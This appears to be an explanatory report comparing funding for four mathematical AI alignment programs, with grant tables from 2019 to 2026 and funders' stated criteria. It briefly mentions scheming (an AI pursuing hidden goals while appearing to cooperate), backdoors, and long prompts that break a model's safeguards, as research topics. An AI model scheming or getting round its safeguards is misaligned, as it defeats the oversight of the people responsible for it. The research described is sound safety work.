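# Why some mathematical AI alignment programs kept their funding: heuristic arguments, singular learning theory, natural abstractions and the contrast with agent foundations

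## The research programs and the people who pay for them

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. Most alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. A smaller number work mainly in mathematics, hoping to understand what AI systems will do before anyone runs them. The oldest of the mathematical programs, agent foundations, studies how idealised agents reason, decide and refer to themselves, largely apart from how engineers build AI today. It lost its main institutional base in 2024, and the field's largest philanthropic funder has mostly judged it not worth funding.

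Three younger programs have continued: heuristic arguments at the Alignment Research Center, singular learning theory at Timaeus, and John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on natural abstractions. The natural abstractions work has relied on small grants, while Timaeus's founders helped start an organisation that received $160 million in 2026. One obvious explanation for the contrast with agent foundations is that the younger programs stay closer to deep learning, the technology behind current AI. Judging that explanation requires knowing what each program does and who decides its funding.

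### Neural networks, and why researchers want more than tests

Deep learning is the training of large neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model, for example, takes in text as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies these numbers by some of the weights, adds up the products and applies a simple operation to the sums, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next word.

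Training sets a network's weights automatically. It starts with random weights and a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the network gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. Gradient descent calculates whether a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it. The update replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where w is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. After enough repetitions, the network can translate or write programs. Its developers know the exact value of every weight but still cannot tell from the weights what the network will do with an input they have not tried.

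Developers test their models, but tests can miss rare failures. If a model does something disastrous on one query in ten million, a million test queries would reveal nothing about nine times in ten, yet a billion queries from the public would lead to about 100 disasters. The public's queries may also differ from the test queries, which could change the failure rate. The founders of Resolution, a nonprofit that grew partly out of Timaeus, want principled reasons to believe that good behaviour in training and evaluations will carry over to long tasks in the open world, where developers have much less control.

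The worry is older than language models. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrated it with a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary search program had to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It could not have done this in a simulation containing only the features its designers thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that even with extensive testing, people also need a formal understanding of why a system should behave well in use. They granted that application has come before theory in many fields, but their claim was about safety-critical applications, where a mistake can kill people.

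### Agent foundations at MIRI

Soares and Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later gave up that assumption. By MIRI's own account, the organisation turned to alignment around 2003, spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities concerned with existential risk, and made agent foundations its focus in 2013.

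According to *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's web page for the agenda, the researchers chose such abstract problems because little was known at the time about the design of future systems, and they wanted questions that almost any advanced system would raise. They asked how an agent can model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should evaluate actions that, as a deterministic program, it will never take, and how it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Soares and Fallenstein compared this work to computer chess. No machine can build the full tree of possible games, but Claude Shannon's 1950 description of an ideal player searching that tree gave later programmers the concepts they needed to justify their shortcuts. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) later treated much the same problems as a single difficulty,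 which is that the agent is a physical part of the environment it reasons about.

A fourth question in the agenda concerned logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who sees every logical consequence of what it believes. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner with limited time who has not calculated the digit should assign this a probability of about 10 per cent. MIRI's work on this question led to *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which examines what makes such guesses good.

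Their answer uses a stock market. Each mathematical sentence is a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence on a given day is the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Winnings and losses count as possible if they occur under some assignment of truth values that the proofs so far leave open. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can exploit (polynomial time is the usual mathematical stand-in for "feasible to compute"). This condition implies that the prices become logically consistent in the limit. It also implies that the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" settles near 10 per cent of a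 dollar for large n, provided no efficient method predicts the digits, and that the reasoner comes to hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without falling into the paradoxes of self-reference.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. On day n, their algorithm takes the first n strategies from an infinite list of all feasible trading strategies. It caps each strategy's losses and combines them into one firm, giving exponentially less weight to strategies further down the list. It then searches through sets of prices until it finds one at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day, however the open questions turn out. The firm's total gain can therefore never exceed a dollar. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the firm would too, so no such trader exists.

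Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its search through candidate prices is inefficient, and most of its good properties hold only after an unspecified time. They also proved a limit that no better construction can remove. The price of every provable sentence tends to one dollar, but there is no computable way to predict how long it will take to get close. If there were, one could wait that long and check the price, and if it was still not close to one dollar, the sentence would have no proof. That would give a mechanical test for provability, which logicians have known since the 1930s to be impossible for theories strong enough to describe computation.

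The construction is far from a neural network, with no weights, loss or gradient descent. A language model does give probabilities to mathematical statements, but the theorem doesn't show whether a clever trader could exploit them, and it provides no quantity that anyone could calculate from the model's weights.

MIRI did look at machine learning, though. In July 2016, some weeks before *Logical Induction* appeared, MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that about half of its research time would go to an agenda on advanced machine-learning systems. From 2017 to 2020 MIRI worked mainly on a new, engineering-heavy line of research, which Soares said at the end of 2020 had "largely failed". It kept the agent foundations team the same size through 2021 and 2022 and did not try to expand it. In 2023 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, and the agent foundations team left the following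 year.

### Three younger programs

This report covers only four of the mathematical programs in AI alignment. Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of a survey of AI safety research, lists nine theoretical agendas, including agent foundations, heuristic explanations and natural abstractions.

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 after running the language model alignment team at OpenAI (EA Forum, *Alignment Research Center*). He later served as technical lead at the US government's AI safety institute and is now ARC's executive director again. ARC lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano, and one person in operations. They study whether someone who has a network's weights can predict how it will behave, and above all how often it will do something catastrophic, without waiting for the behaviour to appear in samples. To make such a prediction, called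 a mechanistic estimate, they use heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity from the structure of a computation by assuming that its parts are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. A heuristic argument is weaker than a proof, and new information can overturn it. ARC describes its current work as trying to understand networks' outputs better than random sampling can.

Timaeus is younger, launched on 22 October 2023 as a remote organisation whose members collaborated mostly through online seminars and a chat server (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023, *Announcing Timaeus*). Its mathematics comes from Sumio Watanabe, whose singular learning theory (SLT) describes Bayesian learning in models where many settings of the weights give the same behaviour, as they do in neural networks. Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics, leads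 the research. The group studies how structure forms in a network during training, which it calls developmental interpretability, and uses measurements from SLT to look for the stages. At the start, it was uncertain whether a theory of idealised Bayesian learners would help with networks that learn by gradient descent. *Timaeus's First Four Months* (Hoogland, 2024) listed "Is SLT useful in deep learning?" among the main uncertainties. In June 2026, people from Timaeus and from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute started a joint nonprofit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). It is now called Resolution, and its founders want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

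Natural abstractions has no institute. John Wentworth discussed the program on the alignment podcast AXRP in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, published in May 2022, and now works on it with David Lorell. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the whole topic has between one and ten full-time researchers, including people with their own approaches, such as Sam Eisenstat. Wentworth and Lorell ask whether the structure of the world would lead a human, an alien and a neural network to certain shared concepts. Their standard example, which appears in Wentworth's yearly strategy statement, *The Plan* (2025), is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, until only the energy, the number of particles and the volume are still useful for prediction. Every observer therefore ends up with the same short summary, however its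 mind works. If something similar holds for the concepts people care about, researchers could hope to find those concepts inside an AI and direct the AI towards them. Wentworth writes that research on physical systems has progressed further than research on how networks represent those systems.

### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, is by far the largest funder covered here, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* describes it as the largest philanthropic funder in the field. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Good Ventures has no staff, so Open Philanthropy's staff found and judged grants, working for most of its history "primarily as outsourced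 staff for Good ​Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name*. Other donors have become more important, and Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing over $100 million from them across all its causes in 2024, and more than twice that by November 2025.

Paid specialists therefore make the judgements, and they can make them quickly. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation and that Coefficient Giving was initially the sole funder.

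Two smaller funders have often backed theory. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations and lets a small group of fund managers decide how to spend them. Many of its applicants are individual researchers. In October 2023 one of its evaluators handled an application from Wentworth by questioning him in public, and the exchange appeared as *Trying to understand John Wentworth’s research agenda*. The evaluator already knew and liked much of Wentworth's earlier work. Other applications may have gone differently, but this one shows how much a reputation within the community can count at such a fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, asks several recommenders to value the applicants separately and combines their valuations with an algorithm, so one strong supporter can be enough for an applicant to get money.

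Governments have also begun to fund this work. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* offered grants of up to £1 million through an open call, now closed. None of these funders is nearly as large as Coefficient Giving, so a program that fails to persuade a few people there may survive on other money but will struggle to grow.

### Measuring closeness to deep learning

"Close to deep learning" is too vague to test an explanation with. Contact with neural networks comes in three grades.

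- **Grade one:** the theory makes claims about trained networks. An example is the claim that a network trained on photographs will form much the same concept of a tree as people have. The claim counts even if nobody has yet looked.
- **Grade two:** researchers have measured the theory's quantities on trained networks. SLT has a quantity called the local learning coefficient (LLC), which is lower the more freely the weights can vary around their present setting without raising the loss. Timaeus has advertised for staff to extend estimates of it to larger language models.
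- **Grade three:** the results have changed how developers train or check networks. A company that held back a model because a mechanistic estimate put its rate of dangerous outputs too high would be an example.

A theory reaches grade one only if it makes a claim about what training produces that examining a trained network could contradict. Logical induction makes no such claim, so it does not reach grade one. A looser standard would let every theory pass. Soares and Fallenstein, for example, hoped to understand problems "faced by almost any sufficiently advanced AI system", a category that includes neural networks.

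The founders of Resolution write that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works in the largest and most capable models. They were arguing for a new organisation, so their claim calls for some caution. But several of them came from Timaeus, so they were also judging their own work. The claim doesn't rule out grade-three results on smaller models.

Contact with neural networks might have persuaded funders even if it was no guide to which research will make AI safer. The evidence for why a program got money is in grant records, funders' stated reasons and the dates on which people applied, quit or changed their minds. Whether the program deserved the money depends on its theorems and measurements, and on whether they eventually help. If Soares and Fallenstein were right that some theory has to come before the systems it describes, a funder who insisted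 on contact with today's networks would have turned down the most useful work for an understandable reason. A program could also deserve all its funding but have received it because a well-known founder applied in a good year.

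## Who received how much, 2019 to 2026

Resolution's $160 million is nearly ten times all the other money in the table below combined. If we exclude it, agent foundations looks much less like the program that lost out. In known grants since the start of 2025, agent foundations researchers have received somewhat more than Timaeus and about six times as much as Wentworth and Lorell.

Most of the figures come from the funders' own lists, mainly that of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which goes back to 2019. SFF's amounts for 2025 and 2026 include matching pledges, which it pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. The table leaves out MIRI because MIRI's general grants paid for much more than agent foundations.

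| Date | Recipient | Program | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | John Wentworth | Natural abstractions | LTFF | $30,000 |
| 2021 | John Wentworth | Natural abstractions | LTFF | $35,000 |
| 2022 | John Wentworth | Natural abstractions | LTFF | $180,000 |
| March 2022 | ARC | Heuristic arguments | Open Philanthropy | $265,000 |
| 2022 | ARC | Heuristic arguments | FTX Foundation | $1,250,000, later returned |
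| Late 2022 | ARC | Heuristic arguments | SFF | $2,179,000 |
| November 2022 | ARC | Heuristic arguments | Open Philanthropy | $1,250,000 over two years |
| Early 2023 | ARC's evaluations team | None of the four | SFF | $3,247,000 |
| 2023 | John Wentworth | Natural abstractions | LTFF | $200,000 |
| Late 2023 | Timaeus | SLT | SFF | $455,000 |
| Late 2023 | Orthogonal | Agent foundations | SFF | $55,000 |
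| 2023–24 | Timaeus | SLT | Manifund, LTFF and AISTOF | About $345,000 |
| 2024 | Timaeus | SLT | Manifund | $80,680 |
| 2024 | Timaeus | SLT | SFF | $343,000 |
| 2024 | ARC | Heuristic arguments | SFF | $197,000 |
| 2024 | Sam Eisenstat | Agent foundations | SFF | $103,000 |
| January 2025 | Timaeus | SLT | Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 |
| 2025 | Timaeus | SLT | SFF | $276,000, of which $206,000 matching |
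| 2025 | John Wentworth | Natural abstractions | SFF | $258,000 |
| 2025 | David Lorell | Natural abstractions | SFF | $230,000 |
| 2025 | Eisenstat, AFFINE, James Payor, CORAL | Agent foundations | SFF | $1,179,000 |
| 2026 | Resolution | SLT and other alignment research | Coefficient Giving | $160,000,000, of which $52,000,000 conditional |
| 2026 | Timaeus | SLT | SFF | $829,000, of which $316,000 matching |
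| 2026 | Dovetail, Eisenstat, Payor, AFFINE | Agent foundations | SFF | $1,929,000 |

### ARC

Nearly all of ARC's known funding for theory dates from 2022. Open Philanthropy started in March with $265,000 for general support. It said ARC was researching alignment strategies that industry could adopt immediately and scale to future systems. The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave $1.25 million the same year.

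FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and ARC decided that the grant morally belonged to the exchange's customers or creditors. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) calls this a straightforward decision because ARC had spent little of the money and had "other supporters happy to fill our funding gap". By 2024 ARC had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, minus legal and administrative expenses. Open Philanthropy recommended a second grant, also for $1.25 million, in the month of the collapse. It looks like a replacement, although Good Ventures describes it only as two years of general support.

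SFF was ARC's largest known backer. It gave $2.179 million in late 2022, more than the two Open Philanthropy grants combined ($1.515 million). SFF gave another $3.247 million in 2023, but that was for ARC's evaluations team, which tested what AI models could do and later became the independent organisation METR. Counting that money as support for heuristic arguments would make ARC's theory funding look nearly twice as large as it was.

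The same team makes ARC's tax returns harder to interpret. ARC received just over $10 million in contributions in 2023, according to Cause IQ, a website that republishes American charities' filings, but that figure covers both halves of the organisation. In 2024 ARC made a single grant of $4.5 million, according to Grantable, a similar website. The grant probably went to METR as its share of the money. ARC's assets fell by half that year, to $3.7 million.

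ARC's $3.7 million would last more than two and a half years at its 2022 rate of spending. It spent $1.4 million that year, when it had eight employees, according to Intellispect's summary of its 2022 return. ARC now lists only six people, but salaries have probably risen since then, so the money may run out sooner.

ARC's income for 2025 and 2026 is not public. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy's grants database listed only the two grants to ARC from 2022. SFF lists $197,000 for ARC in 2024 and nothing afterwards. Private donors may have given more without announcing it. ARC has clearly had enough money to keep employing its researchers, but the public record doesn't show that its funding has grown.

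### Timaeus and Resolution

Timaeus began with small grants. In 2023 its founders asked for about $145,000 on Manifund, a website where donors, including "regrantors" with budgets to give away, fund projects directly. They returned to Manifund in 2024 with a larger proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. By then they had raised $800,000, of which $455,000 came from SFF and about $345,000 from Manifund, LTFF and AISTOF, another AI safety fund.

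In its second Manifund proposal, Timaeus asked for $670,000 for eight months of work on language models, and donors gave $80,680, or 12 per cent. Timaeus planned to measure how deeply safety training changes a model, look for hidden backdoors, study how long prompts can break a model's safeguards, and build an evaluation that examined a model's internal structure as well as its behaviour. In a closing note of August 2026, Timaeus's Jesse Hoogland wrote that the group had not built the backdoor detector or done the work on long prompts, and attributed this partly to the shortfall and partly to changed priorities. The proposal focused squarely on real networks, but that alone was not enough to attract Manifund's donors.

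Open Philanthropy began supporting Timaeus in January 2025, fifteen months after Timaeus launched, by recommending two grants for operating expenses totalling $1,557,000. This was almost twice what Timaeus had raised by the time of its second Manifund proposal. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) gives the purpose as using SLT to understand how training data and network design determine a model's behaviour beyond its training examples, which "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment".

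SFF kept funding Timaeus, but on stricter terms. Of its $276,000 for 2025, $70,000 was unconditional. SFF offered the remaining $206,000 as a match, paying 75 cents for every dollar Timaeus raised elsewhere by 30 September 2026, so Timaeus needed about $275,000 from other donors to receive the full amount. The UK AI Security Institute also funded some of the work, but Hoogland's note does not include the amount.

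Resolution's grant came next, with a guaranteed base of $108 million, 69 times the size of Open Philanthropy's support for Timaeus the year before. Another $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The base includes a small budget for Resolution to pass on to outside researchers and to shared services that alignment researchers use, so some of the money may reach other programs.

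Not all of the $160 million should be counted as money for singular learning theory. Only some of Resolution's founders came from Timaeus, and the organisation plans to work on several areas. It will also spend heavily on things a small theory group does without, including AI systems to do part of the research, processors for experiments, and salaries well above those of other nonprofits. The grant comes to $4 million a person with 40 staff, or $2 million with 80. Resolution's announcement does not specify how many years the money must last or how much of it will go to the theory.

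### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's four LTFF grants total $445,000. The title of the first, from 2019, begins "Building a theory of abstraction for embedded agency" and later mentions "real-world systems for a tight feedback loop". Embedded agency was MIRI's subject, so LTFF's first grant for natural abstractions funded work that Wentworth presented as agent foundations. The real-world systems could have been something other than neural networks, such as a box of gas.

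Wentworth's LTFF grants of $180,000 in 2022 and $200,000 in 2023 were each about five times the fund's average grant. LTFF paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues 2023, *April 2023*). Over the following eleven months it made 141 grants, averaging $38,000 (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). LTFF evidently thought well of Wentworth's work, but it pays out only a few million dollars a year, divided among more than a hundred people.

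In 2025 SFF added $258,000 for Wentworth and $230,000 for Lorell. Of this, it had already promised $200,000 to Wentworth and $130,000 to Lorell as "speculation grants", which SFF makes before a round ends and then subtracts from the final award. Neither appears on SFF's list for 2026. Wentworth's known grants since 2019 come to $703,000, about $100,000 a year, and Lorell's $230,000 brings the program's known total to $933,000.

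### Agent foundations

Benjamin Todd helped evaluate applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024 (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). That December, Todd wrote that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and that its adviser, Open Philanthropy, had judged most agent foundations work to be below its funding bar. Todd added that Open Philanthropy was not infallible and that some of this work might still be worth funding.

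Todd guessed that many of the organisations Good Ventures would not support could reach only about 25 per cent of the available philanthropic capital. Todd also estimated that in SFF's 2024 round, their projects had to look 1.5 to 3 times as good per dollar as others to get funded. These figures are one evaluator's impressions of a mixed group, which also included political campaigns, nuclear security and think tanks outside the United States that didn't want to appear under American influence. Nobody has published a separate estimate for agent foundations.

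SFF's grants for those years fit Todd's description. Its table lists $55,000 in 2023 for Orthogonal, a small agent foundations group, and $103,000 in 2024 for Sam Eisenstat's research. MIRI received $883,000 through SFF in 2020, nothing for itself from 2021 to 2023, and $54,000 in 2024. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI several million dollars of general support in 2019 and 2020. It's unclear how much of that money paid for agent foundations, because MIRI was then working mainly on its newer, engineering-heavy research.

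In 2025 SFF recommended $593,000 for Eisenstat, $244,000 for two projects at the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), $202,000 for James Payor and $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). The total of $1,179,000 was more than eleven times the previous year's figure, though only 3.4 per cent of the $34.3 million SFF recommended in the round.

MIRI's leaders had some say in this funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares among the six evaluators on the round's main track, which accounts for $446,000 of the agent foundations money. The field also had support from outside MIRI, since a separate track of three evaluators, without Bourgon or Soares, accounts for $461,000. The remaining $272,000 was allocated using an average of everyone's valuations. SFF also offered MIRI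 itself $1.6 million that year, mostly in matching funds, but by then MIRI was prioritizing policy and communications.

In 2026, Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, joined Jaan Tallinn as a funder of SFF's round and provided $1,799,000 of the $1,929,000 for agent foundations, or 93 per cent. The largest award went to Dovetail, which runs a research fellowship in agent foundations under Alex Altair, a former MIRI fellow. Moskovitz gave it $1 million and Tallinn gave $19,000. Moskovitz also gave $435,000 for Eisenstat, $198,000 for Payor and $166,000 for AFFINE.

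Two years after Todd wrote, Moskovitz was paying for more of this work than anyone else in the table, although Coefficient Giving, whose main donor he is, had turned most of it away. This doesn't mean that Coefficient Giving has changed its mind, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has its own evaluators and its funders can adjust the final amounts. SFF named only Tallinn as the funder when it invited applications for the round, so the applicants probably weren't counting on Moskovitz's money.

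### Comparing the programs

SFF's grants are the best basis for comparison because SFF considered all four programs under broadly the same procedure. The totals below are for its last three rounds and include matching pledges and Moskovitz's contributions.

| SFF round | ARC | Timaeus | Wentworth and Lorell | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $197,000 | $343,000 | $0 | $103,000 |
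| 2025 | $0 | $276,000 | $488,000 | $1,179,000 |
| 2026 | $0 | $829,000 | $0 | $1,929,000 |
| Total | $197,000 | $1,448,000 | $488,000 | $3,211,000 |

Agent foundations received more from SFF than the other programs, despite its reputation as unfundable. It received 2.2 times as much as Timaeus and 6.6 times as much as Wentworth and Lorell.

Adding the other funders changes the order. ARC and Timaeus have each received about $3.9 million, agent foundations $3.3 million and natural abstractions $0.9 million, excluding Resolution, the returned FTX grant and ARC's evaluations team. Six recipients shared the agent foundations money, and Eisenstat received the most, about $1.2 million, which is less than a third of Timaeus's total. Resolution's grant is 41 times ARC's total, 49 times that of agent foundations and 171 times that of natural abstractions.

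The comparison depends heavily on the date. At the end of 2024, just after Todd wrote, Timaeus had raised about $1.2 million, almost eight times the $158,000 raised by the agent foundations recipients in the table. Some of the growth in agent foundations funding since then has probably only replaced salaries that MIRI paid from its own funds until its team left in 2024.

The totals also depend on how work is labelled. Shallow Review's survey places Eisenstat's work under natural abstractions. Moving Eisenstat's grants there from agent foundations would make the two programs' totals about equal, with natural abstractions at $2.1 million. One Dovetail researcher also lists natural latents, the central concept in Wentworth and Lorell's recent work, as an interest. The distinction between the least-funded of the younger programs and agent foundations is therefore partly one of labelling, but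 no relabelling of this kind could close the gap between Resolution and everyone else.

### What grant lists leave out

Funders publish only the applications they accept, so their lists of grants don't show who was rejected. Zhang and colleagues reported that LTFF accepted 159 of 825 applications, or 19.3 per cent, between May 2023 and March 2024. Over the previous sixteen months, the fund had accepted 37.4 per cent. A theorist who was funded in 2022 but not in 2024 may have done equally good work both times and been rejected because the fund had become stricter.

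LTFF's public reports for that period also omit some grantees. Bergal and colleagues noted that 52 of the fund's 327 grantees, who received $1.41 million between them, had asked it not to report their grants publicly. Agent foundations researchers often work alone and apply for small sums, so these omissions could understate their total more than that of an organisation such as Timaeus, which has reason to announce its grants.

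It is also easy to credit money to the wrong organisation, because small groups often receive grants through an established charity that handles their accounts. SFF's awards to Wentworth and Lorell went to Lightcone Infrastructure, and all or part of Eisenstat's went to MIRI. A total of SFF's payments to MIRI would therefore include money for Eisenstat's research and for the forecasting project AI Impacts. Grant records also omit salaries paid by universities and governments. For example, British taxpayers paid the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team before Resolution existed.

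A list of grants also doesn't show whether someone missing from it was refused or never applied. ARC's absence from SFF's last two rounds could mean that SFF rejected it, that ARC never applied, or that a private donor met all its needs. The same goes for Wentworth and Lorell in 2026. Todd pointed out that Open Philanthropy had too few staff for the number of possible grants and could easily miss individuals, new organisations that needed less than $250,000, and requests that needed a quick answer. Many of the agent foundations grants in the table are below $250,000, so Open Philanthropy may never have fully considered some researchers.

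A small grant may also be all that a group can use. After its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round*, a list of what it would have done with more money. ARC would have received nothing from another $5 million and $110,000 from another $10 million. The evaluators may have doubted heuristic arguments or thought that an organisation with millions of dollars in the bank could wait. By contrast, Coefficient Giving promised Resolution $52 million more than the new organisation could yet show it would need.

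## The case that closeness to deep learning decided it

Open Philanthropy gave some of its reasons for choosing what to fund in its 2021 and 2025 calls for proposals. Grant lists seldom include such reasons, so these calls are the best evidence that agent foundations lost out on funding because it was too far from deep learning.

Beckstead and Bergal (2021) wrote the first call for Open Philanthropy. Its title, *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment that work with deep learning systems*, states the main requirement. Beckstead and Bergal concentrated on futures in which developers build advanced AI out of large neural networks. They invited proposals for up to $1 million over two years in four areas: measuring and forecasting risks, improving the human feedback that models learn from, interpretability (working out what algorithms a network has learned), and making AI systems truthful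 and honest. MIRI had picked its abstract problems because nobody knew how engineers would build advanced AI. Beckstead and Bergal assumed they would use large neural networks, and on that assumption a theorem about idealised reasoners was of little use unless someone could connect it to a network.

Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists the resulting grants, which totaled $16.6 million in April 2022. It names 24 recipients, all but one at universities or other academic institutions. ARC is not among them. It received two grants separately that year, but Open Philanthropy explained the second in similar terms, as support for research into "techniques that could be adopted in existing machine learning systems".

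### Theory in the 2025 call

The second call, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), explicitly asked for theory, so the 2021 call is hard to read as a preference for experiments over theory of any kind. The 2025 call offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. Open Philanthropy argued that people trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets because of tested theories of how they work, and that AI needs something similar. It expected many current safety techniques to break down once AI systems could outwit the people supervising them, and it wanted "fundamental research toward a more principled theory" of how these systems behave. Soares and Fallenstein had made much the same argument in 2014. The funder and MIRI's old research team therefore agreed that AI safety needed theory but differed over which theory to fund.

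Open Philanthropy marked its favourite areas with a star and those where proposals would face a high bar with a dagger. Its longer guide for applicants, the *TAIS RFP* (2025, short for "technical AI safety request for proposals"), describes each area in detail. Three passages cover work close to ARC's, Timaeus's and MIRI's.

"White-box estimation of rare misbehavior", the problem of predicting rare outputs from a network's internals, came from ARC. Open Philanthropy took its definition of the problem from ARC's Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton.

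Singular learning theory appears under "inductive biases", the tendencies that lead training to one solution when many others would fit the data equally well. Open Philanthropy hoped a theory of these tendencies could help predict scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate.

Research on agency comes at the end of an area marked with a dagger, on conceptual clarity about AI risk. It includes how to recognise an agent, which superintelligent minds would stay coherent when they reflect on themselves, and whether an AI represents its goals separately from its beliefs. Agent foundations researchers study these questions. No area was devoted to natural abstractions, but Wentworth and Lorell could have proposed work on the structures that networks tend to learn, which Open Philanthropy included under inductive biases.

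| | Estimating rare misbehaviour | Inductive biases | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark in the main call | Star | None | Dagger |
| Eligibility criteria | None beyond the problem itself | Realistic assumptions; researchers must check that real networks don't commonly violate their claims | Deep engagement with earlier work; a strong record on philosophically difficult problems |
| Preferred evidence | Estimates that researchers can compare with brute-force sampling | Regular experiments, first on toy models and then on language models as early as possible | Some connection with experiments wherever possible |
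| Warnings | None | Experiments are more sensible than theory wherever they can answer the question | High bar; poor tractability; the funder may be unable to recognise useful proposals |

The guide has no star beside white-box estimation, but it calls the topic a favourite for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds, and ARC's staff fit that description very well.

Oddly, the strictest eligibility rule applied to inductive biases, so anyone proposing work on SLT had to plan to check it against real networks. A proposal on agency could qualify with no experiments, and Open Philanthropy partly excused the lack of them in earlier work because agency researchers study powerful systems that don't exist yet. But Open Philanthropy discouraged agency proposals by marking the topic with a dagger, which meant that applicants considering several topics should choose a different one.

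Open Philanthropy described past progress on agency as "extremely difficult and divorced from real-world AI systems" when explaining why it would like to see experiments. It justified its high bar separately, saying that the topic had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". These remarks support the deep-learning explanation only if agency research proved intractable because researchers had no real systems on which to test their ideas. Open Philanthropy never quite wrote this, but it is a natural reading, because otherwise it is hard to see why experiments would help.

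### Why a funder might want experiments

Open Philanthropy generally thought researchers should answer questions about today's language models by experiment whenever they can. It wanted theory for questions that experiments can't settle alone, such as whether any possible input would make a model misbehave. It also expected theory to matter more as AI systems improve, partly because people may then have reason to distrust what those systems tell them.

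The simplest argument for this view is that an experiment can show a theorist to be wrong. Suppose a method predicts from a network's weights that a certain output will occur once in every 100,000 inputs. Ten million random inputs should then produce it about 100 times. If they produce it 1,000 times, the method is wrong by a factor of ten, and its inventors have to find out why. Open Philanthropy wanted tests of this sort, and it preferred researchers to begin with events that sampling can still measure, so that they could check a new method before trusting it on events too rare to sample. A method that works at one in 100,000 may still fail at one in a billion, but there is little reason to try it on rarer events if it has already failed at one in 100,000.

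Such a test also helps the funder, since someone who cannot follow the mathematics can still compare 100 with 1,000. Definitions are much harder to judge. If a researcher proposed a definition of "agent" that included thermostats, critics may call it absurd, and the researcher could reply that a thermostat is a very primitive agent. No measurement would settle the dispute, so the funder must guess whether the definition will lead anywhere, perhaps years before it does. As a partial remedy, Open Philanthropy suggested trying out methods for identifying agents in complex simulated environments where some agency emerges.

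Open Philanthropy ultimately wanted predictions about powerful systems like language models, so it ruled out theory that relied heavily on unrealistic assumptions. A correct theorem about a reasoner with unlimited time may not help predict what these systems will do.

If all this is right, the disadvantages of agent foundations compounded one another. Its researchers had no network on which to measure their quantities, so they had little to show a sceptical funder. The funder could not easily tell good work from bad and made few grants, which left fewer people to look for a connection to deep learning. ARC and Timaeus could at least propose a measurement and report the result. This explains how a funder that openly wanted theory could still turn down most of the oldest theoretical program in the field.

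### Where the criteria and the grants disagree

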